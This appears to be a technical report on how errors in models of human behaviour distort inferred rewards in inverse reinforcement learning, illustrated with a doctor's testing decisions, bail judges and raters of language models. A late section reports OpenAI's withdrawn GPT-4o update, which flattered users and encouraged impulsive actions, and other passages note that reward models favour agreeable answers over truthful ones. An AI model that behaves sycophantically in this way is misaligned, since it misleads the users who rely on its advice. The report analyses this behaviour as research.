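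### When a false model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a model of the person as a function from reward functions to behaviour. The person has the true reward function R* and behaves according to g, so the observer sees g(R*). The observer believes that people behave according to f, and therefore infers a reward function R̂ with

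f(R̂) = g(R*).

Suppose an observer infers a person's reward function by assuming the behavioural model f, when the person actually behaves according to g. The model f is robust to g if the inferred reward function R̂ is always equivalent to the true one, R*. Skalse and Abate also require that f could have produced the behaviour, and that R̂ is equivalent to R* when f is the correct model. They assume unlimited data, so their results concern only the error that more data would not remove.

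R̂ and R* can be equivalent in two senses. In the weaker sense, the same behaviour is best under both. In the stronger sense, both rank all possible behaviours in the same order, which matters if a system can't achieve the best behaviour and has to choose between imperfect options.

A short lemma establishes that, in general, the false model is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some other reward function equivalent to their own. The table shows what this implies for the three standard models.

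| Assumed model | The observer always learns the best behaviour if the person | The observer always learns the full ranking if the person |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Is optimal and sometimes takes each of the best actions | (Never, even if the model is true) |
| Boltzmann | Takes every action sometimes, and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Causal entropy | Acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same best behaviour | Follows the causal-entropy model, with any amount of noise |

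An observer who uses the optimality model takes whatever the person does to be best, so any error by the person leads to a wrong inference. With the Boltzmann model, the observer infers only that the most frequent action is best, so the person can make many errors without misleading the observer, as long as the best action is still the most frequent.

The doctor who slips for 5% of patients meets the Boltzmann condition, since she makes the right choice 95% of the time. This is consistent with the earlier finding that her obvious cases always lead a Boltzmann observer to infer c = 0.5, because in those cases the best behaviour is the same for c = 0.5 and c = 0.1: treat the sick and send the healthy home. The guarantee holds only for the kinds of patient the observer has seen, so it doesn't cover a patient at q = 0.3.

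An observer who sees every level of risk and can give each its own reward recovers the doctor's threshold but still gets the ranking wrong, because every mistake looks equally bad to the observer. A doctor with c = 0.1 loses 0.2 in total by sending home two patients at q = 0.2, and 0.9 by sending home one who is certainly having a heart attack. Under the inferred reward, the two smaller mistakes are together worse than the large one.

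The doctor who halves every probability fails even the weaker condition, because she usually chooses wrongly when q is between 0.1 and 0.2. Confusing the two noise models can also reverse which action appears best. Suppose that β = 1 and that sending a patient home is better by 0.5 than admitting them to either of two wards. A doctor who follows the causal-entropy model keeps 55% of patients, because there are two ways to keep them. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise in each action will wrongly conclude that keeping them is better.

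A wrong β does no harm in this framework because it only rescales the inferred reward, as Villin and colleagues also point out. This holds only if the observer does not fix the scale of the rewards.

### Slightly wrong discounting or dynamics

An observer of a sequential task must also assume how much the person discounts the future and how actions change the state of the world. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that none of the standard models is robust to an error in either assumption, but their test is strict, since it requires the inferred preferences to lead to exactly the same best behaviour as the true ones. They expected an almost correct discount factor to lead to almost correct conclusions, but left this for later work.

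The later work, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that this expectation fails in the worst case. It replaces the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance between reward functions, called the STARC distance. To calculate it, they first remove everything that does not affect how a reward function ranks behaviour. This means removing potential shaping and any shifting of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged. They do this by taking the smallest reward function that differs from the original only in these ways, then scale the result to length 1 and call it s(R). The distance is

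d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all behaviour in the same order and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders. Any reward function is at distance 0.5 from one that values all behaviour equally. The paper also gives 0.5 for unrelated reward functions, but its formula gives about 0.71. The distance is useful because it gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward a system could lose in the worst case by following the inferred reward.

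By this measure, no model that is invariant to potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, for any permitted error below 0.5. This applies to all three standard models, however close the assumed discount factor is to the true one. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary considerably, so the observer's assumption may be far off.

An appendix to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains the result with a choice between a direct route and a detour. In the hospital, a doctor might discharge a patient today, or run a test today and discharge the patient tomorrow. Suppose that her discount factor is 0.9 a day and she values testing first 0.5 more than discharging today. Adding 90 to the reward for testing and subtracting 100 from the reward for tomorrow's discharge does not change her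 behaviour, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.91, the same changes total 90 − 91 = −1, so discharging the patient today looks better by about 0.5.

An observer who assumes 0.91 cannot tell which of these reward functions the doctor has. We can make the changes larger, in one direction or the other, to construct two doctors who behave identically but whose reward functions rank the options in nearly opposite orders at 0.91. The distance between these two reward functions approaches 1, so any reward function the observer infers is about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

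The result for dynamics works in the same way, and it requires an error about only one action in one state. Suppose a treatment succeeds 80% of the time, and we add 20 to the reward for success and subtract 80 from the reward for failure. The average reward is unchanged, because 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80. An observer who believes the treatment succeeds 79% of the time would calculate that the average falls by 1.

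These examples depend on very large rewards that almost cancel. With a discount error of 0.01, the changes must be about 100 times as large as the difference they create. Few doctors would value a test at +90 and the discharge after it at −100. The theorem covers every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one bad case makes a model count as not robust. They suggest that excluding such reward functions might avoid the problem, but the observer would have to be sure not to exclude the true one.

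Another theorem in the 2024 paper concerns small changes in behaviour. Under the Boltzmann model, a doctor who slightly prefers option A to option B might choose A 50.5% of the time, and a doctor who slightly prefers B might choose A 49.5% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a change of one percentage point would make one doctor's choice rates match the other's. Excluding reward functions that are small overall does not solve this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of terms that don't affect the ranking.

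This problem doesn't affect our doctor's c because her costs always add up to one, so she can't be nearly indifferent about everything. If β = 4 and c = 0.3, changing how often she treats patients at q = 0.3 by one percentage point changes the estimate of c by only 0.01.

### When the damage stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures error in the model of the person by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

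When actions are continuous, a model of a person can be almost right and still lead to a badly wrong estimate of their reward. For any record of behavior, any assumed model and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward function. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

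The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. Suppose a doctor can prescribe any dose between 0 and 1, and the record contains one dose. If her values are of one extreme kind, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a dose within a tiny band around the recorded one. Otherwise, she behaves exactly as the model predicts. If the band is narrow enough, she still almost never chooses a dose in it, so the model is accurate overall. But the recorded dose is strong evidence that she has those extreme values, and the observer misses it. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to match the record exactly.

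Their positive result needs two conditions. First, a unique reward function must fit the person's behaviour best under the true model. Second, the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward parameters, under both the true model and the assumed one. This means that it curves downwards everywhere, by at least some amount κ. Roughly, once a change in someone's values has made an action less attractive to them, a further change in the same direction must not make it more attractive again. If both conditions hold,

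average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) × average divergence,

where θ* contains the true reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred ones. The first average is over possible records. The second is over the states that the person visits, using only the true reward, so errors about situations that never arise do not count. Because the left side is squared, halving the limit on the distance requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

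Suppose a doctor has β = 4 and c = 0.1, and would treat 40% of patients if she acted on habit alone. Her habit has the same effect as adding 0.1 to c, so an observer who ignores it will estimate c at 0.2. If q is spread evenly, the average divergence is about 0.013 and κ is about 0.19, so the theorem bounds the error at 0.36. The actual error is 0.1, and more data will not reduce it. The observer cannot calculate this bound without knowing how the doctor's behaviour differs from the model.

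The second condition can also fail for ordinary errors. Under the threshold rule, a small change in the slipping doctor's c usually changes none of her decisions and then suddenly changes one, so the log-probability is a step rather than a smooth curve. The condition still fails if we add Boltzmann noise to her choices, because her slips keep the chance of treatment above 5%. As c rises, the log-probability levels off towards a floor, so it curves upwards there. Hong and colleagues give another counterexample, a simple navigation task, and caution that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors without any warning.

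Hong and colleagues also derive limits for two specific errors. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, γ* and γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A similar limit applies to false beliefs about dynamics. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is 4.4. This is too loose to be useful, since tossing a coin would give a divergence of at most 0.69. But it does show that the divergence shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other.

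The experiments gave better results than these limits suggest. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, and the person either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too much. In the game Lunar Lander, the observer inferred the landing pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

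Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people, then tested models that mixed the network's behaviour with near-optimal flying. The more human behaviour a model included, the more accurate the inferred location was.

This is encouraging, but the observer inferred only one number in each experiment, so there was little room for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. The models also improved by including more of the behaviour they were meant to explain. Researchers normally have to improve a model without knowing the right answer, and a change that makes it more realistic in one respect may not bring it closer to the person overall.

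### Guessing how noisy a person is

Many researchers set β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) find that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it, and they recommend erring on the low side.

Skalse and Abate find that a wrong β is harmless, but they assume unlimited data and let the scale of the reward absorb the error, whereas Ghosal and colleagues use a few pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions. The doctor's c also has a fixed scale. Suppose an observer watches a doctor with β = 4 and c = 0.3 see 100 patients with obvious heart attacks and 100 healthy patients, and treat them at exactly the rates the model predicts. The table shows what the observer would infer for three assumed values of β.

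| Assumed β | Estimate of c | Standard error according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Both wrong values of β lead to a wrong estimate of c. With β = 1, the true c is only a little more than one standard error from the estimate, so the observer still considers it plausible, but with β = 20 the observer has practically ruled it out.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. One is that a higher assumed β makes the observer more confident, and another is that after the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if a doctor with c = 0.1 sends home a patient at q = 0.4, she gives up 0.3. The probability of that decision under her true values is then at most e^(−0.3β), which is about 30% for β = 4 and about 0.25% for β = 20.

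Even if the person is optimal, the true reward is not always a best-fitting one for an assumed β. The proof of the remaining proposition, that it always is, leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. For example, when an optimal doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, the likelihood is σ(β(1 − c)), which is highest at c = 0 whatever the doctor's real c is. A low β is therefore safer than a high one, but it can still bias the estimate.

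Ghosal and colleagues first estimated β from simulated people pursuing known rewards, using five pieces of feedback on each of four reward functions. When these people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. They then simulated three biases: short-sightedness, attention only to the most intense moments, and optimism or pessimism about chance events. With demonstrations as feedback, a fitted β gave better results than β = 1 for the first two biases but not for optimism and pessimism. An observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one using either value of β.

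Fitting β does not necessarily remove the error caused by a systematic bias, although Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a noise model with a fitted β can approximate many such biases. The noisy doctor who halves every probability, with β = 8 and c = 0.1, is an example. If researchers observe her in a simulated emergency room where they have set c at 0.1 and q is spread evenly, the best-fitting β is about 3.2. An observer who then uses this β for her real decisions will estimate c at about 0.155, however many decisions there are. The lower β makes the observer less confident in each decision, which is useful when the record is short, but the estimate remains too high. The observer has also left evidence unused, because the simulated decisions could have been used to discover that she halves probabilities.

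The failure with optimism has a related cause. The best-fitting β varied between reward functions, so a value that suited the known rewards did not suit the unknown one. At some strengths of the bias, no reward function fitted the behaviour well at any β. At one strong level of short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model's fit was stable and accurate, but it was almost equally good for every candidate reward, so the observer could not tell the rewards apart.

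Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, they estimated β from the other four. This improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest benefit came when the system chose which kind of feedback to ask for, since β also affects which kind is more informative. In their simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when the simulated people were very noisy, even with the same β for both.

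The study is small, and the researchers gave people slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Such controls probably cause errors in many directions, which a noise model fits better than it would fit a consistent bias. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

### Where the two sides agree

The negative and positive theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a unique reward function, which rules out the nearly cancelling rewards that the negative results on discounting and dynamics depend on. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is usually false, and that two sets of parameters can be close and still rank behaviour in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both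 limitations.

Both sides therefore support the conclusion that a small error in the model does limited damage if the observer has good reason to consider only a narrow range of values, and if each of those values would lead to clearly different behaviour. The doctor's c meets these conditions when there are enough uncertain patients. A reward function with a free parameter for every possible event does not meet them, so small errors in the model can combine with the ambiguity to produce a large error.

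Villin and colleagues' newer guarantee for misspecified experts assumes, much like Skalse and Abate's lemma, that one reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. A single reward function does explain the doctor who halves probabilities, because she always acts like someone with a different c. Whether that c, 0.2, is close enough to the true 0.1 depends on what is at stake. The doctor who ignores the ECG violates the assumption, because the c that best fits her decisions changes with the mix of patients.

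*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in the model of the person from errors in estimating that model with a limited class of functions. If the model of the person is wrong, the method still has a well-defined target reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds how much an inexact model of the environment can distort what an observer learns from comparisons. The bound assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it does not cover a wrong model of the person.

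Sometimes the mistake is in the record, which omits something the doctor saw. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the person's actions look optimal. For a doctor with c = 0.1 who sends home a patient at q = 0.4, the change would have to lower the risk to 0.1. An observer can then ask whether the doctor could plausibly have learned something at the bedside that lowered the risk that far, though the calculation alone cannot show that she did.

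## Which errors people make, and which models capture them

How much harm a wrong model does depends on how people err, which we can learn only from experiments and records. The evidence closest to the models in this report comes from doctors and judges at work, people choosing between products, and people rating language models' answers.

### When a third option changes the choice

The noise model predicts how people's choices will change when someone adds an option, so experimenters can test it by adding one. Suppose that doctors choose between drug X, which works well but has strong side effects, and drug Y, which is milder but less effective. Experiments of this kind, which Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers reviewed in 2006, have found three effects that violate IIA:

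- **Similarity:** adding a drug much like X takes most of its share from X and little from Y. Tversky analysed this effect in 1972.
- **Compromise:** people may choose X more often than drug C when these are the only two options, but choose C more often once Y is added and C becomes the middle option.
- **Attraction, or the decoy effect:** adding a drug that resembles X but is slightly worse raises X's own share, although almost nobody chooses the new drug. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this in 1982.

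The similarity effect is Debreu's objection observed in practice, and correlated noise can account for it. The decoy effect is harder to explain. In a random-utility model, anyone who finds X the best of three options on some occasion also finds it better than Y alone then. Adding an option therefore can't raise X's share, however the noise is distributed or correlated, unless the new option changes how good X or Y seems.

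An observer who overlooks the decoy's effect will overvalue X. Suppose doctors split evenly between X and Y when there is no decoy, but when there is one, 60% choose X, 38% choose Y and 2% choose the decoy. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives X and Y equal rewards without the decoy and puts X ahead by log(60/38), or 0.46, with it.

The decoy and compromise effects also grow when people deliberate for longer and shrink under time pressure. This is hard to reconcile with Ortega and Braun's account of noise, in which more deliberation brings choices closer to the option with the highest reward. Decision field theory (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) models the process behind these effects. Attention moves between the options' features, preferences build up over time, and similar options compete more strongly with each other. The theory models a specific bias, and someone has to specify which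 options are similar.

A restricted-choice model can produce the decoy effect if the decoy changes what people consider, for example by drawing the attention of doctors who would otherwise look only at Y. A bound on excess risk allows all three effects, and the bound can be small if X and Y are almost equally good. None of these effects can arise in a single yes-or-no decision or a comparison of two answers, but they can mislead an observer who combines choices from menus of different sizes.

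### Doctors who test for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide whether to test an emergency patient for a blocked heart artery, a decision very close to our running example. The tests are expensive, and the definitive one is invasive. The data covered 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm to predict, from information available when the patient arrived, whether a test would lead to treatment. They then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions on visits left out of its training data.

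Doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. In the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with about $46,000 in the highest-risk fifth. Yet doctors tested only 38% of all patients whose predicted risk was high enough for the highest-risk fifth.

The doctors may have been right to disagree with the algorithm, because they had information that it lacked. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. They therefore checked what later happened to untested patients. In the highest of ten risk groups, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk exceeds 2%.

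Doctors who recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, still more than twice the guideline threshold.

Staff on some shifts test more than staff on others, which provides a natural experiment. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third. Across all patients, more testing made no significant difference.

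These doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones, which values alone cannot easily explain. A doctor who cared more about missed heart attacks, or earned money from each test, would test too many patients by other people's standards but still test the riskiest ones first.

### What the doctors got wrong

To study the doctors' errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built risk models with increasingly many variables. The model that best predicted whether a test would lead to treatment used 224 variables, but the one that best predicted whom doctors would test used only 49. Doctors weighted these 49 variables mostly in line with the risk. This is good evidence for the restricted-choice model, though the researchers call it suggestive. One reason for caution is that test results exist only for tested patients, so the two comparisons cover different groups.

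The doctors also gave some variables too much weight. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. More generally, doctors gave too much weight to symptoms that are typical of heart attacks, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe this with a model of stereotyping in which the doctor perceives the risk of a patient with symptom M as

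(true risk given M) × g(share of heart-attack patients with M / share of other patients with M),

where g is an increasing function. This is the kind of substitution that Kahneman describes, in which someone judges probability by resemblance.

Suppose a doctor with c = 0.1 judges the risk to be twice its true value in patients with chest pain and half its true value in patients with nausea. She will test patients with chest pain when q is at least 0.05 and patients with nausea when q is at least 0.2. An observer who estimates c separately for each group will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as a needless test for patients with chest pain, but only four times as bad for patients with nausea. An observer who assumes that her values do not depend on the symptom will find that no single value of c fits both groups, and so discover the error. Laidlaw and Russell's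 family of weighted scores is a restricted-choice model that can allow for such wrong weights.

The differences between shifts show how an observer using a noise model can mistake other influences for values. On the shifts with the least testing, staff tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients and 5.8% of the highest-risk ones. On the shifts with the most, they tested 3.0% and 32.3%. In both cases the log-odds of testing rise by 2.7 from the lowest-risk group to the highest. An observer using the Boltzmann formula would infer the same β for both and attribute the whole difference to c, as if staff on low-testing shifts cared less about missed heart attacks. But the staff may have perceived the patients differently, for example because a triage nurse who noticed a patient sweating did or didn't mention it to the doctor.

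On every kind of shift, staff tested fewer than half of the highest-risk group, so the estimated c would also be higher than that group's risk. The observer would conclude that the doctors did not want to test these patients, even though testing more of them reduced deaths.

The study covers one hospital in detail. It found both kinds of error again in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, although those records lacked ECGs and laboratory results.

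### Bail judges and a test for mistakes

Judges in New York City decide whether to release a defendant before trial based on the risk that the defendant will not appear in court. As with the doctors, an observer knows neither the judges' values nor everything they learned about the defendant. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) proves that without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions could come from accurate predictions. If a judge's values can depend on everything in the record, they can explain any difference in how the judge treats two defendants.

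Rambachan solves this by assuming that some facts affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's values. For example, a judge may prefer to be lenient with the young, but care about a defendant's past failures to appear only because they predict future ones. Among defendants of the same race and age group, the judge should then release those below some level of risk and detain those above it. If the released defendants with one record of past failures miss court more often than the detained defendants with another record would have, the judge must have ranked them wrongly, whatever private information the judge had.

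Nobody knows how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. But the courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges release some of the same kinds of people that strict judges detain. The behavior of these released defendants sets an upper limit on the failure rate among the detained, and the test uses that limit.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, who together decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes if their values could depend on race and age, and 32% did if their values could depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. Random-utility models allow the observer to treat noise as private knowledge, but private knowledge cannot fully explain the decisions of the judges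 who made systematic mistakes.

The test's reliability depends on the assumption about values. A judge may think it worse to detain a parent of young children, who may also find it harder to get to court. If the records lack information about children, the test could count this preference as a mistake. The result also depends on which outcome the judges care about. When Rambachan and Ludwig included re-arrest as well as failure to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed the test.

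Judges who failed the test tended to underreact to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. All the detectable mistakes concerned defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. This pattern doesn't fit the Boltzmann model well, because errors in that model become rarer as the stakes rise. However, wrong rankings are also easier to detect among defendants whose risks differ greatly.

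The test can't detect every systematic error. The doctor who halves every probability would pass it, because she still ranks her patients correctly. Some of the judges who passed may have similar biases.

Rambachan also uses a model much like a bound on excess risk, but calculates the shortfall from the record instead of assuming it. Among judges who failed the test before a correction for multiple comparisons, mistakes reduced expected utility by a median of 0.073 when values could depend on race and age. Avoiding this loss would be equivalent to reducing the share of released defendants who fail to appear by about 10 percentage points. The calculation does not assume any particular cause for the mistakes.

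Knowing where judges err can be enough to improve decisions, even if the judges' values remain uncertain. Rambachan estimates that using an algorithm to decide only the cases of the highest- and lowest-risk defendants would do no worse than the judges, and up to 20% better, on a measure that combines detentions and failures to appear. Replacing every decision could do up to 25% worse, depending on how society weighs the two. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that when bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

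### People who rate language models

People who compare answers from language models often prefer the longer one, but the size of this preference varies a lot. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual study of automated judges that also recorded human choices, the preference was strongest in Hindi, where people favoured the longer answer 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the preferred answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, people tended to favour the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

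A preference for length is not necessarily an error, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two methods of removing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where users compare chatbots, warns that the effect of an answer's style is hard to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

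The evidence on formatting is weaker. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the one with headings, bullet points and bold text 57% of the time. With 60 judgements, the sampling error is about 6 percentage points, so they may have had no preference. A third volunteer chose the first answer in every pair. Because the researchers had randomised the order, those choices give no information about which answers the volunteer preferred, and a noise model could represent them with β close to 0.

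That study defines bias in an automated judge as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. This definition cannot be applied to human raters, so the observer needs other evidence of what they value. The facts can provide that evidence when raters favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises earlier research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference, and the resulting preference model favoured some agreeable answers over truthful ones.

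Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this. Raters may prefer an answer that seems supportive even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the agreeable answer is correct. If the second reason is important, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, though Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture. If it is right, having someone else rate the answers would reduce the bias.

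There is less evidence on confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be affected when developers correct for length. A developer who penalises length could therefore get shorter answers that are more confident or more flattering.

If a whole group of raters shares a bias, the usual methods treat it as part of the reward. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO learned the bias in every setting tested, while the paper's own method removed most of it. One dataset had a planted bias, so the researchers knew how much to remove. The other came from real raters, and it is unclear how much of their preference for length or formatting was a mistake.

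The restricted-choice model offers another explanation. According to *compar:IA*, some users may not read both answers carefully and may instead rely on cues such as length, tone or formatting. If longer answers are better on average, choosing the longer one is a sensible rule for someone who does not read them carefully. An observer who knew this could infer that the rater values quality and uses length as a sign of it. But the rule stops working once developers train a model to write long answers regardless of their quality.

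### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

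OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI used user approval in both training and testing, so its tests were poorly suited to finding errors in what users approve of. The expert testers' doubts were separate evidence. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

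Under a noise model, a thumbs-up for flattering advice would be evidence that the user values flattery. A model of temptation, like the one Evans and colleagues used for Alice and the doughnut shops, could instead represent someone who enjoys flattery now but would rather have honest advice. To tell these two cases apart, an observer would need more evidence, such as what users think of the same advice a month later.

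### Errors against models

A bound on excess risk or a model of a specific bias can represent every error described here, if the observer knows the right bound or bias. The table compares the other three models.

| Error | Noisy choice | Restricted choice | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar options split one share | Only with correlated noise; otherwise undervalues them | If people consider only one of them | Results cover only two options |
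| Decoy and compromise effects | No; overvalues the option that gains | If the menu changes what people consider | Results cover only two options |
| Doctors use too few variables | No; the estimate of c changes with the mix of patients | Yes | Only if their scores are also limited |
| Doctors overweight typical symptoms | No; looks like more concern for patients who have them | If they still choose the best cutoff | Only if their scores are also limited |
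| Judges underreact to risk | May fit well, but with the wrong values | If they underreact because they ignore evidence | No; gives the wrong values |
| Slips unrelated to the stakes | No; obvious cases always suggest c = 0.5 | No; one slip can leave no rule that fits | No; one slip can leave no rule that fits |
| Raters favour length, formatting or agreement | No; treats them as part of the reward | If raters use them as signs of quality | No; treats them as part of the reward |

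Most real decisions combine several of these errors. The emergency doctors ignored useful variables, gave too much weight to chest pain, and tested more or fewer patients depending on the shift. An observer who models one error well can still infer the wrong values because of another. Suppose a doctor with c = 0.1 halves every probability and also slips for 5% of patients. An observer who adds a slip rate to the model will predict her decisions better, but will still conclude that c is 0.2.

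A model can therefore predict people well without having found their values. In the heart-attack study, the additional information in the 224-variable model helped predict which tests would lead to treatment, but not whom doctors would test. Of the high-risk patients whom doctors failed to test, 74% were in the fifth of patients whose risk the 49-variable model understated most. A system trained only to predict the doctors' decisions would gain nothing from the information needed to find these patients.
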